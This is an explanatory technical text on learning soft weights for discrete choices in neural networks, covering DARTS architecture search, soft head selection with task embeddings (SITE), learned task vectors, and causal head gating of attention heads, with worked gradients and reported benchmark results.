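At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixtures back into choices. The simplest rule is argmax, which keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection. For image classifiers, Liu and colleagues kept the two strongest incoming operations at each of the cell's four intermediate nodes, each from a different earlier node. They excluded the zero operation so that every node had exactly two inputs. They then discarded the network weights and trained a larger network from scratch, with 20 of the chosen cells instead of the eight used in the search.

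On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of small images, the resulting network had an error rate of 2.76%. The search took four GPU days in total for four runs, each of which produced one cell. Comparing the four cells to pick the best took another GPU day, and the final training took 1.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Search cost (GPU days) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2.65% | 2,000 |
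| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| Random search | 3.29% | 4 |
| DARTS with $\xi=0$ | 3.00% | 1.5 |
| DARTS with both gradient terms | 2.76% | 4 |

DARTS came close to the best earlier results with less than a five-hundredth of the compute. Random search was only about half a percentage point worse, so a good set of options accounted for much of the accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tried learning the scores and the network weights on the same data, with no separate validation set. Two versions of this approach had errors of 4.16% and 3.56%, both worse than random search. They suspected that the scores had overfitted the training data.

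DARTS is now one of the older methods of its kind. Shukla and colleagues, who also propose a successor, list more than a dozen variants that try to make it more stable or use less memory. They say such methods typically take 1 to 10 GPU days, compared with over 1,000 for reinforcement learning and evolution. They also describe newer approaches that estimate an architecture's quality before training or use language models to guide the search, and a general shift toward large pretrained models.

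### From operations to heads

A head resembles a connection with only two options. In Park and Rhee's method, the options are the head's own output and its task embedding. In Nam and colleagues' method, they are the head's own output and zero. With scores of $z$ and 0 for the two options, the softmax weight of the first is

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z+e^0}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This function is the sigmoid, so each head needs only one number. It equals 0.5 at $z=0$ and approaches 0 as $z$ becomes very negative and 1 as $z$ becomes very positive.

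| | DARTS | Soft head selection |
|---|---|---|
| Choice to make | One of eight operations per connection | Own output or a replacement, per head |
| Continuous weights | Softmax over the operations | One sigmoid per head |
| Network weights | Trained during the search | Frozen |
| Objective | Two nested problems | One loss |
| Last step | Keep the strongest operations and retrain | Optional, with no retraining |

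The frozen model makes the mathematics much simpler. Since $w$ no longer depends on the scores, the inner problem disappears, along with the second gradient term and the one-step approximation. Park and Rhee minimize one loss, the model's error in predicting the answer, and ordinary backpropagation gives its exact gradient. If $o_h$ is the head's own output, $t_h$ its task embedding and $\tilde o_h=(1-\alpha_h)o_h+\alpha_h t_h$ the mixture, then

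$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_h}=(t_h-o_h)^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\tilde o_h}$$

This is again the attribution-patching estimate, computed with every other head at its current mixture. The 1,024 weights for a model like Llama-3.1-8B can still overfit to chance features of the training prompts. Park and Rhee use validation data only to choose which saved version of the weights to keep.

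Their starting value of 0.5 also helps with the two toy circuits from the previous section. A scan that starts with all heads on or all off finds a slope of zero in one of the circuits. At $a=b=0.5$, the slope is 0.5 in both, so gradient descent initially raises both heads' weights in either circuit.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, applied the frozen version of DARTS to whole layers of a language model. They wanted to reduce the compute Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needs for long texts by replacing the attention in most of its 36 layers with a faster approximation called linear attention. They prepared a linear version of every layer in advance, froze all other weights, and learned only the softmax scores for the options in each layer. The loss was lower when the model agreed with the original and higher when its layers needed more compute. Without that compute penalty, the search would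 keep the original attention everywhere. A run took about 20 minutes on one GPU. They then kept the highest-scoring option in each layer and trained the whole model further.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with 15 other selection rules, most of which build the model from scores for individual layers. With five full-attention layers left, their model scored 72.99 on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, and the best of the other rules scored 70.75. With nine and 18, the lead shrank to about half a point. These small leads are weak evidence for learning the choices jointly, because they took the other rules' scores from another paper and chose the models they reported from about 50 searches.

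### Why each head has its own sigmoid

If all the heads shared one softmax, their weights would have to sum to 1. Two heads that should both have a weight of 1 could get at most 0.5 each, and each of 1,024 heads would start at about 0.001. Raising one head's weight would lower the others, even if all the heads were necessary. A separate sigmoid for each head lets any number of weights approach 1.

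*Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) had already made this change in architecture search because of a recurring failure of DARTS. Skip connections make the mixed network easier to train, so their weights grow quickly, and the softmax then forces down the weights of the convolutions beside them. In a search on ImageNet, a large image collection, DARTS chose skip connections for 11 of the 19 layers, and the final network's accuracy was only 66.4%. A skip connection helps most when combined with a convolution, but argmax keeps only one of them.

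Chu and colleagues gave every operation its own sigmoid, added a penalty that pushes the weights toward 0 or 1, and kept the operations whose weights were above a threshold. On the same ImageNet layers, this produced a network with 75.6% accuracy. But the network could keep up to two operations per layer, so the gain doesn't come only from replacing the softmax with sigmoids. On CIFAR-10, their networks had an average error of 2.54%.

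Later tests make the accuracy gains look less certain. In *confopt*, Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods of the DARTS family, including *Fair DARTS*, on nine variations of the original search problem. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one variation to another. In a deep, narrow network with the usual operations, *Fair DARTS* had a lower average accuracy than DARTS over nine training settings (83.7% against 84.9%) but a higher best accuracy (90.9% against 88.5%). The better reason to use sigmoids for heads is that all heads normally run at once, rather than as alternatives to one another, and a task may use many of them or very few.

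### Why the best mixture may not give the best choice

Choosing a single operation is the same as using a mixture with one weight at 1 and the others at 0. The best mixture is therefore at least as good as the best single operation, but keeping only the operation with the largest weight can give a poor result. In the example with three operations, gradient descent reached zero loss with the largest weight, 0.394, on the convolution. Argmax would keep the convolution, whose output of 6 gives a loss of 9, even though the identity, with a weight of only 0.318, outputs 2 and gives a loss of 1. The convolution had the largest weight because it could pull the average up toward the target of 3.

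The same thing can happen with heads. Suppose the model answers best when two heads together add 3 units of some signal, and that inserting the task embedding at full weight adds 6 units through head A and 2 through head B. The loss is $(6\alpha_A+2\alpha_B-3)^2$. Starting from 0.5 each, gradient descent on the sigmoid scores ends near $\alpha_A=0.35$ and $\alpha_B=0.45$, where the loss is zero. Rounding both weights to the nearest whole number removes both heads and gives a loss of 9, while keeping only B would give a loss of 1. The learned weights are also not unique, because $\alpha_A=0.17$ and $\alpha_B=1$ add almost exactly 3 units too.

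These losses are nonlinear in each weight, so the best value can lie between 0 and 1. The earlier toy circuits are linear in each head's weight, so some setting with every weight at 0 or 1 is always as good as the best mixture.

In real networks, rounding can sharply reduce accuracy. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) reports that keeping only the strongest operations and connections in a DARTS network, without retraining, reduced its validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.87% to 10.34%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Every part of the network had adapted to mixed inputs during the search, so changing each connection caused errors that built up through the layers. *The devil is in discretization discrepancy* (2024) reports a similar collapse after removing only 20% of a network's connections.

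The loss is small if one weight is already close to 1. *PEML* (2026), a paper on adapting models to several tasks at once, gives a bound for softmax weights. If the largest weight is at least $1-\epsilon$, and performance changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two sets of weights, then taking the argmax changes performance by at most $2L\epsilon$. The bound is $0.02L$ for a largest weight of 0.99, but $1.21L$ for the 0.394 in the example, which is too loose to guarantee much. In the paper's test, taking the argmax changed performance by 0.7 percentage points.

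DARTS could partly recover from a bad rounding step because Liu and colleagues trained the final network from scratch. During that training, a convolution that outputs 6 where the network needs 3 can learn to output 3. Heads in a frozen model can't adapt this way. Park and Rhee avoid the problem by keeping the fractional weights when the model answers questions, which is enough if the aim is better answers. A researcher who wants to name the heads that matter still has to round the weights and then test the rounded set on the unchanged model.

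## Learning how much task information to mix into each head

Park and Rhee wanted a model to perform a task without examples in its prompt. Their method runs the model once on few-shot prompts, stores each head's average output, and inserts the stored vectors whenever the model later receives a question without examples. The learned weights set how much of its stored vector each head receives. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Park and Rhee called the method SITE, for Soft Injection of Task Embeddings. In the final version, published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Park and colleagues kept the acronym but expanded it as Soft head-selection for ICL-derived Task Embeddings, where ICL stands for in-context learning.

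### How SITE works

One of the test tasks is to give the last letter of a word as a capital, so the answer for "clean" is "N". The first stage builds 50 few-shot prompts for this task. Each contains ten words with their answers and then one word without an answer, with "Q:" before every word and "A:" before every answer. The model processes all 50 prompts, and the average of each head's last-token outputs is that head's task embedding $t_h$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings take up about half a megabyte.

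The second stage learns the weights. The model, whose own parameters stay fixed, now receives a zero-shot prompt such as "Q: pillow A:". At the last token, every head passes on a mixture of its own output and its task embedding:

$$\tilde o_h=(1-\alpha_h)\,o_h+\alpha_h\,t_h,\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_h}}$$

A mixing weight $\alpha_h$ of 0 leaves the head's output unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces it completely. MTV, an earlier method that samples sets of heads, allows only these two values. SITE mixes all the heads in the same run, so $o_h$ in a late layer already reflects the mixing in earlier layers.

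Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. If the model assigns "W" a probability of 0.1 after "pillow", the loss is 2.30, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Every score $z_h$ starts at 0, so every mixing weight starts at 0.5. Park and Rhee then take 400 steps with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.2. The loss has no penalty term to encourage a small number of heads or weights close to 0 and 1. Every 50 steps, they measure the loss on up to 100 validation examples, and they keep the weights with the lowest validation loss.

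In the third stage, the model answers new questions with the stored embeddings and the learned weights. SITE changes the head outputs only once, at the last token of the prompt, even when the answer is several tokens long. This works because the model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed. Changing the residual stream at the last prompt token also changes that token's keys and values in the layers above, and every later token can attend to them. An implementation that doesn't store keys and values must repeat the change at that position each time it generates a token.

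### The gradient for one mixing weight

As $\alpha_h$ rises, the mixture $o_h+\alpha_h(t_h-o_h)$ moves in a straight line from the head's own output towards its task embedding, and its derivative is $t_h-o_h$. The chain rule then gives the slope from the previous section, $(t_h-o_h)^\top\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial\tilde o_h$. SITE adjusts the score $z_h$ instead of $\alpha_h$ itself, and the derivative of the sigmoid is $\alpha_h(1-\alpha_h)$, so the slope that training uses is

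$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_h}=\alpha_h(1-\alpha_h)\,(t_h-o_h)^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\tilde o_h}$$

Backpropagation computes the last factor, which accounts for every path from the head to the answer, including paths through later heads at their current mixtures.

Suppose a head's output had two numbers instead of 128. Let its own output be (1, 0), its task embedding (3, 2) and the gradient of the loss at the mixture (−0.4, 0.1). The embedding minus the output is (2, 2), so the slope of the loss with respect to $\alpha_h$ is 2 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.1 = −0.6. At the starting weight of 0.5, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25, so the slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_h$ is −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15. The loss falls as the score rises, so the update increases the head's weight.

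The slope is small if the head produces nearly the same vector with and without examples, because then $t_h-o_h$ is close to zero. It is also small if the answer barely depends on the head, or if the weight is already near 0 or 1. The sigmoid's factor is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at a weight of 0.99.

Adam removes much of this difference in size because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of how large that gradient has been. Its first step is almost exactly as long as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so slopes of −0.15 and −0.00015 both move the score from 0 to 0.2 and the weight from 0.50 to 0.55. About 23 steps of that length in the same direction would bring a weight to 0.99. When the slope keeps changing sign between questions, Adam's average of recent gradients stays small and the weight moves little.

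This helps explain a pattern Park and Rhee observed in Llama-3.1-8B. For every task, roughly 80 to 90% of the weights ended close to 0 or 1, although no penalty pushed them there, and rounding every weight to 0 or 1 reduces accuracy only slightly. They attribute the pattern to the sigmoid and to heads for which the embedding consistently helps or consistently hurts. With Adam, even a very small benefit can bring a weight close to 1 if it is consistent, so a head with a weight of 0.99 does not necessarily have a larger effect than one with a weight of 0.7.

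### One update when both heads are needed

The starting value of 0.5 is important when two heads are useful only together. Suppose a model guesses the answer with a probability of 0.1 unless heads A and B both receive the task information:

$$p=0.1+0.9\,\alpha_A\alpha_B,\qquad \mathcal L=-\ln p$$

The slope of the loss with respect to head A's weight is $-0.9\,\alpha_B/p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Multiplying this slope by $\alpha_A(1-\alpha_A)$ gives the slope for A's score. Head B has the same slopes with A and B exchanged. With both weights at 0.5, $p$ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 and the loss is 1.12. The slope for each weight is −0.9 × 0.5/0.325 = −1.38, and the slope for each score is a quarter of that, −0.35. One Adam step raises both scores to 0.2 and both weights to 0.55, which raises $p$ to 0.372 and lowers the loss to 0.99. Raising either weight makes the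 slope for the other steeper, since $\alpha_B$ appears in the slope for A and $\alpha_A$ in the slope for B.

| Starting weight of both heads | Probability of a correct answer | Slope for each score | Weight after one Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | −0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.1001 | −0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for head A's weight has head B's weight as a factor, and vice versa, so when both weights start at 0, both gradients are 0 and neither weight changes. Gradient descent from the unmodified model would therefore miss this pair, as a patching scan does.

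A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, but starting at 0.01 would be nearly as bad for plain gradient descent, because the slope there is about 390 times smaller than at 0.5. Adam would still climb from 0.01 in this noise-free example. In a real run, however, each step uses different questions, and chance differences between them could easily outweigh such a small slope.

Starting every head at 0.5 puts the model in a state that is neither an ordinary zero-shot run nor an ordinary few-shot run, so the model might not have worked at all. But Park and Rhee's training curves show that accuracy was already fairly high at the first step, compared with zero-shot prompting. Validation loss then fell and accuracy rose over the 400 steps.

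### Accuracy with and without examples

Park and Rhee tested SITE on the 57 simple tasks that Todd and colleagues assembled for function vectors. In the 29 abstractive tasks, the model must produce something that is not in the question, such as a translation. In the 28 extractive tasks, the answer is a word in the question. Park and Rhee compared SITE with ten-example prompts and with two methods that also prepare the model for each task in advance. LoRA, a widely used form of fine-tuning, trains small matrices that it adds to the model's own. I2CL condenses the examples into vectors, which it adds to the model's internal states with learned strengths.

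| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy on the 57 tasks |
|---|---|
| SITE, no examples in the prompt | 90.02% |
| LoRA | 86.76% |
| I2CL | 79.89% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 76.76% |

SITE scored 13 points higher than ten-example prompting, but it used many more than ten correct answers, first to build the embeddings and then to train the weights. LoRA is a fairer comparison because it also trains on labelled data. SITE scored 3.3 points higher than LoRA with a similar training time, while learning 1,024 numbers instead of about 3.4 million.

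Results for the separate tasks, from Park and Rhee's first version, show that the gain over ten examples is very uneven.

| Task | Ten examples | SITE |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the alphabet after a word's first letter ("microphone": N) | 2.9% | 98.8% |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 18.6% | 90.5% |
| Last letter of a word, as a capital | 24.0% | 93.0% |
| Number of letters in a word | 38.6% | 82.5% |
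| Alphabetically last of five words | 23.3% | 44.3% |
| English to French | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| English to German | 75.5% | 69.3% |
| Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 72.3% | 62.7% |

The eight tasks with the largest gains all depend on letters, word length or a word's place in a list, and they account for about two thirds of the total improvement. On the other 49 tasks, the average gain is about 5 points. SITE does worse than ten examples on six tasks: the commonsense questions, translation into German and Spanish, and three tasks about the locations of parks and landmarks. Ten examples already work well on most of these, so the embeddings have less to add.

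Adding examples to the prompt can close the gap with SITE on some tasks but not on others. Park and Rhee increased the number of examples to 100 on six tasks. Accuracy eventually matched SITE's for classifying news, naming a musician's instrument and finding organizations in a sentence. It rose only slightly for giving the last letter as a capital, picking the middle word of five and picking the alphabetically last word of five. Perhaps the model can carry out these last three operations but does not reliably infer from examples which operation the user wants.

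Accuracy depends little on how many prompts the embeddings are averaged over. With one ten-example prompt instead of 50, average accuracy was 88.7%, and with five it was 89.7%. Most tasks reached their best accuracy with embeddings from prompts that had only two examples. Prompt format also made little difference, with SITE scoring between 89.0% and 91.2% across five formats. Park and Rhee conclude that the weights contribute more than the number of examples used to compute the embeddings, although replacing the embeddings with random vectors lowered accuracy.

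They also tried learning one set of mixing weights for all 57 tasks. At each step they picked a task at random and inserted that task's embeddings, and they trained for 1,000 steps instead of 400. Average accuracy was 75.3%, slightly below the result with ten examples. The embeddings alone therefore don't explain the 90%, and the locations where the model receives them also have to suit the task.

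### Harder tests and other models

Park and colleagues added three harder benchmarks in the final version. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using examples that people wrote to mislead language models. MMLU-Pro has difficult exam questions, mostly with ten options, and BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks. With SITE, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.31% on ANLI, 38.78% on MMLU-Pro and 58.04% on BBH. Few-shot prompting and earlier embedding methods did worse than SITE across the kinds of task tested. LoRA scored lower than SITE on ANLI but slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and BBH.

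That reversal is consistent with what each method can change. SITE specifies the task by shifting the outputs of existing heads at one position, and it can shift each output only along a single line. LoRA can change how the model processes the whole question. Most of the difficulty of a letter task may be in knowing the rule, whereas the task is explicit in an exam question, which is hard for other reasons.

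In the first version, average gains over prompting with ten examples ranged from 10.1 to 13.9 percentage points on the 57 tasks, across 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In the final version, the range is 10.2 to 14.3. Park and Rhee used the same learning rate and number of steps for all 12 models, so the gains don't come from tuning these settings to each one.

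Smaller models gained less on some of the letter tasks. In Gemma-3-4B, SITE raised accuracy at picking the alphabetically first of five words only from 23.3 to 28.6%, compared with 18.6 to 90.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model may be unable to sort words reliably, in which case no choice of heads would help. But the two models also differ in their training, so size may not be the cause.

### Which layers can use the embeddings

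To see where task information has to enter, Park and colleagues divided Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers into three groups. For each group they trained a new set of mixing weights, inserting embeddings only into the heads of those layers.

| Layers with mixing weights | Heads | Average accuracy on the 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First third (0–9) | 320 | 81.54% |
| Middle third (10–20) | 352 | 84.87% |
| Last third (21–31) | 352 | 44.43% |
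| All layers | 1,024 | 90.02% |

Either the first third or the middle third of the layers is enough to beat ten examples in the prompt. The first third adds 71.7 points to the unmodified model's zero-shot accuracy of 9.85%, and the middle third adds 75.0. All the layers together add only 80.2 points, so the contributions of these two groups must overlap heavily.

The last third is much less useful, although it has as many heads as the middle third. By the time the residual stream reaches layer 21, the model has done most of its processing of the question without the task information, and few layers remain to use it. Late heads may also largely carry the answer itself, which a task embedding can't supply for a new question because it is an average over 50 prompts with different answers. Park and colleagues' test doesn't separate these two explanations.

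The accuracies show what an intervention can achieve in each group of layers, but not how much each group contributes when all of them have mixing weights. When some layers are left out, training can compensate by giving more weight to the remaining heads. The same caution applies to Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness.

SITE needs labelled examples of each task, though Park and colleagues report that 30 to 50 are usually enough. It also needs access to the model's internal activations, so people who can only send text to a model and read its reply cannot use it. SITE makes a single change at the end of the prompt, which suits tasks with short answers that the first token or two determine. Park and colleagues do not extend it to multi-step reasoning, and they describe better performance on complex reasoning as a direction for future work.

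### Adding up the heads instead of mixing them

Another way to learn weights for task information is to keep every head's own output and add something to it. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from function vectors, which give all the selected heads equal weight. They build a task vector as a weighted sum of average head outputs and learn the weights by gradient descent in a frozen model. They had presented the idea at a workshop in 2024, a year before SITE's first version.

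The full design has one vector for each layer. If $\bar a_{\ell,j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the vector is

$$v_\ell=\sum_j\omega_{\ell,j}\,\bar a_{\ell,j}$$

and the model adds $v_\ell$ to its hidden state at that layer. GPT-J has 448 of these weights, one for each head. A sum placed directly after the attention part of a layer would have the same effect as changing each head's output from $o$ to $o+\omega t$. SITE changes it to $(1-\alpha)o+\alpha t$. A SITE weight of 1 therefore removes whatever the head was computing from the question, while Saglam and colleagues' method always leaves it in place. In their method, a weight can also be negative, so that the model subtracts a head's average output, or larger than 1.

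Saglam and colleagues trained the weights for language tasks on five-example prompts with shuffled answers, so the task information had to come from the added vectors. At every step, they recomputed each head's average output from 100 unshuffled prompts. Training took about 120,000 steps for each task, compared with SITE's 400, but much of that difference comes from their learning rate of 0.00005, at which Adam needs roughly 20,000 steps to change a weight by 1.

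They compared the result with function vectors and three other kinds of task vector on 15 tasks, once with no examples in the prompt and once with five. Their method had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 19. The exception was the task of finding a location in a sentence when the prompt had no examples, where it scored 27.3% and function vectors scored 37.9%.

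| GPT-J, average over 15 tasks | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| With a function vector | 24.5% | 53.3% |
| With learned weights for all heads | 41.2% | 65.6% |

Learned weights on all 448 heads did clearly better than an equally weighted sum of a few selected heads. With them, the model answered questions without examples about as accurately as the unmodified model did with five examples. SITE went well past the accuracy reached with ten examples, but this doesn't prove that mixing is better than adding, because Park and Rhee used a newer model and different tasks, and no test has compared the two designs under the same conditions. The difference may also come partly from function vectors and their successors adding information to a head's output without removing what was there.

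Saglam and colleagues also tested the approach outside language. They used a small GPT-2 model with 9.5 million parameters, trained from scratch to predict an unknown function's next output from a list of input-output pairs. For linear functions, the training lists had up to 41 pairs, and the model did worse on longer lists because it had never learned to handle the later positions. With 96 learned weights, one for each head, it kept its accuracy on lists of up to 101 pairs, even when the weights were learned on lists of only 56. LoRA, with 196,608 trainable parameters, brought no notable improvement. Saglam and colleagues take this as evidence that their weights capture the task and don't merely fine-tune the model. However, they attribute LoRA's failure to its dependence on the original model's position information. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about ordinary language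 tasks, in which the positions are familiar and LoRA comes close to SITE.

SITE's weights are also easier to interpret than Saglam and colleagues'. Every SITE weight starts at 0.5, so any departure from 0.5 comes from training. Saglam and colleagues draw their starting weights from a standard normal distribution. After training, the weights lay between −3 and 3 on every task, and heatmaps of them showed no meaningful pattern. The range is uninformative because about 99.7% of draws from a standard normal distribution lie within it before any training. If a head has little effect on the loss, its weight may stay near its random starting value, and the final value alone doesn't show whether a weight was learned.

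One can go further and train the task vector itself instead of building it from the heads' average outputs. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that vectors trained this way are more accurate than extracted ones and work at any layer or position. (LTV stands for "learned task vector" in that paper and "learnable task vector" in Saglam and colleagues' work.) A trained vector can point in any direction, including directions that no combination of average head outputs would produce. But it has no weight for each head, so it can improve a model's answers without showing how the heads rank.

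## Learning how strongly each head's own output counts

SITE's mixing weights and Saglam and colleagues' weighted sums both bring in information from other prompts. Gates import nothing. A gate $G_h$ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the head's own output:

$$\tilde o_h=G_h\,o_h$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, a gate of 0.5 halves it, and a gate of 0 sets it to zero, which is a zero ablation. SITE would scale the heads in the same way if every task embedding were the zero vector, with $G_h=1-\alpha_h$. Gates trained on antonyms could make "cold" more likely after the bare prompt "hot:", but only by weakening heads that make other continuations more likely.

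The slope of the loss with respect to a gate is $o_h^\top\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial\tilde o_h$. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by the average absolute value of this slope in the intact model, whereas gate training recomputes it after every step.

| | Head's new output | Allowed weights | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight (SITE) | $(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,t$ | 0 to 1 | Last token of the prompt |
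| Gate (causal head gating) | $G\,o$ | 0 to 1 | Every token |
| Attention head reweighting | $(1+\beta)\,o$ | Any number | Every token |

### Why one fit is not enough

Nam and colleagues call their method causal head gating. They freeze the model, put a gate on every head just before the output projection, and train the gates on prompts with target texts. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, which can be one word or a worked solution of many lines. Unlike patching, the method doesn't require pairs of prompts that match except for one controlled difference. Such pairs are hard to write for open-ended tasks. As examples, Nam and colleagues give two competition problems, one about an infinite sum of cosines and one about an equation with complex solutions, that are unlikely to fit a shared template. Training the gates takes minutes, even in models with billions of parameters.

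A single round of training leaves an ambiguity, however. Heads that help the task get higher gates and heads that hurt it get lower ones, but if a head has no effect, its gate has no reason to move. A final gate near 1 could mean that the task needs the head, or only that nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes all the gates in one direction. With each gate written as the sigmoid of a score $z_h$, the loss becomes

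$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h \text{clip}(z_h)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its target text, and the clipping stops the push once a score is far from zero. A positive $\lambda$ rewards high scores and so pushes the gates toward 1. A negative $\lambda$ pushes them toward 0.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Train the gates with $\lambda=0$, so that only the task matters.
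2. Continue from those gates with a positive $\lambda$, which favours keeping heads. The result is $G^+$.
3. Go back to the gates from the first stage and continue with a negative $\lambda$, which favours removing heads. The result is $G^-$.

The second and third stages start from the same point, so a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should come from the push and not from two unrelated training paths. *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, the accompanying code's page on the Python software index PyPI, includes an example that trains ten sets of gates at once. The example uses a penalty weight of 0.15 and runs 500 updates without the extra term and 500 with it.

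### From two gates to three roles

Three imaginary heads illustrate what the two pushes do. Suppose that opening head A's gate from 0 to 1 steadily lowers the loss by 2, opening head B's gate raises it by 2, and opening head C's gate has no effect. Suppose also that the push has a strength of 0.1 on every score and stops at scores of −4 and 4, which correspond to gates of 0.02 and 0.98.

In the removal fit, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is

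$$-2\,G(1-G)+0.1$$

The first part comes from the task and the second from the push. They balance when $G(1-G)=0.05$, at a gate of about 0.95, so head A stays open even though the push acts to close it. In the retention fit, the push acts to open head B's gate, but the task keeps it at 0.05. Nothing opposes the push on head C, so its gate goes to 0.98 in the retention fit and 0.02 in the other.

Nam and colleagues compute three scores from the two gates. Facilitation is $G^-$, interference is $1-G^+$, and irrelevance is $G^+\times(1-G^-)$.

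| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helps the task | 0.99 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B, hurts the task | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| C, has no effect | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.96** |

One passage in their paper swaps the two gates in the irrelevance formula. That version would give head C a score of almost 0, which doesn't fit their description, so this section uses the unswapped formula.

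A head labeled "irrelevant" can still affect the loss. Since $G(1-G)$ is never larger than 0.25, a head that lowers the loss by 0.3 produces a slope of at most 0.075 against the push of 0.1. Its gate therefore closes in the removal fit and opens in the retention fit, like head C's. In this example, only heads with an effect above 0.4 can get another label, and a stronger push would raise that threshold. The label also depends on where the gate starts. If head A's gate began the removal fit below 0.05, the push would close it. The first stage, which has no push, makes this unlikely by opening the gates of useful heads.

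An ablation scan misses interchangeable heads, but the removal fit keeps one of them. Suppose either of two heads can lower the loss by 2 on its own, and using both lowers it no further. Both gates are open at the start of the fit, so neither head seems necessary and the push lowers both gates. As the gates close, each head matters more, and a slight advantage for one of them grows until its gate ends near 0.95 and the other near 0.02. The fit preserves their shared function but labels one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, even though they are equivalent. Chance can decide which head is kept, which may be one reason gates vary between random seeds.

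A head could also end with a low $G^+$ and a high $G^-$ if it helps when few other heads are active and hurts when many are. Nam and colleagues mention that the two fits diverge in rare cases, which may reflect complex interactions like this.

With gates, as with zero ablation, a head can look necessary only because later layers rely on the constant part of its output.

### Roles in four Llama models

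Nam and colleagues trained gates for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used three datasets: mathematics problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax and multiple-choice commonsense questions. They repeated the training with ten random seeds for each model and dataset.

To check the roles, they ranked the heads by one of the three scores and went down the list. At each step they set the heads' gates to 0 and then to 1, leaving the other gates at their $G^+$ values, and compared the log-probability of the target text under the two settings. Closing more and more facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, and closing irrelevant heads barely changed it. Closing interfering heads raised it until none of those heads remained. Facilitation scores were also high for heads that activation patching had identified.

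The results for facilitating and interfering heads are partly expected, because the gates were trained to improve the same log-probability. The check also starts from the gated model, and removing a head could have a different effect in the unmodified model, where the interfering heads are fully active. The result for irrelevant heads is more informative because the check closed up to 50 of them together, which could have revealed interchangeable heads.

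The tasks differed in how many heads they used. The table counts a head as having a role if its score for that role is at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

The remaining 8 to 11% of heads either interfere or have no score as high as 0.5. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because it is more complex and involves several steps of reasoning. Answer length could also contribute, because the loss sums log-probabilities over the whole target text. The benefit of a head that helps slightly with each token can therefore outweigh the push when the solution is long, but not when the answer is a single word. Separating these explanations would require a test with targets of equal length.

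The distribution of scores was very similar in all four models, with an average pairwise correlation of 99.2% and a minimum of 94.92%. These correlations are presumably between overall distributions and not individual heads, since the number of heads varies from 512 to 1,024 across the models. They show that tasks use similar proportions of heads in different models, which is a weaker result than finding the same heads in each.

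### Separating examples from instructions

A facilitation score doesn't show which part of a task a head helps with. To complete a list of antonym pairs, a model has to work out from the examples that the user wants antonyms and produce the right one. Heads that help with either step are facilitating, so Nam and colleagues designed a contrastive version of their method to tell the steps apart.

They wrote two kinds of prompt for each of six tasks from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors. One had ten examples. The other had a written instruction, such as a request for a word with the opposite meaning, and a single example. They then trained one set of gates to preserve performance on one format and destroy it on the other:

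$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrastive}}=\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}-\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}$$

They also intended to include a term that encourages removing heads, but the formula as printed has it in both losses, so the two would cancel. Closing the right gates should disable one format and spare the other if the two formats rely on different heads, but no set of gates can do both if they rely on the same heads.

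Nam and colleagues trained the gates on five of the six tasks at a time in the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model and tested them on the sixth. When they trained the gates to forget the example format, accuracy on the held-out task fell to zero with ten examples. With instructions, it stayed well above zero in most cases and was often close to its original level. When they trained the gates to forget the instruction format instead, accuracy collapsed with instructions and was generally preserved with examples. The gates had never been trained on the held-out task, so they must have disabled something that the tasks share.

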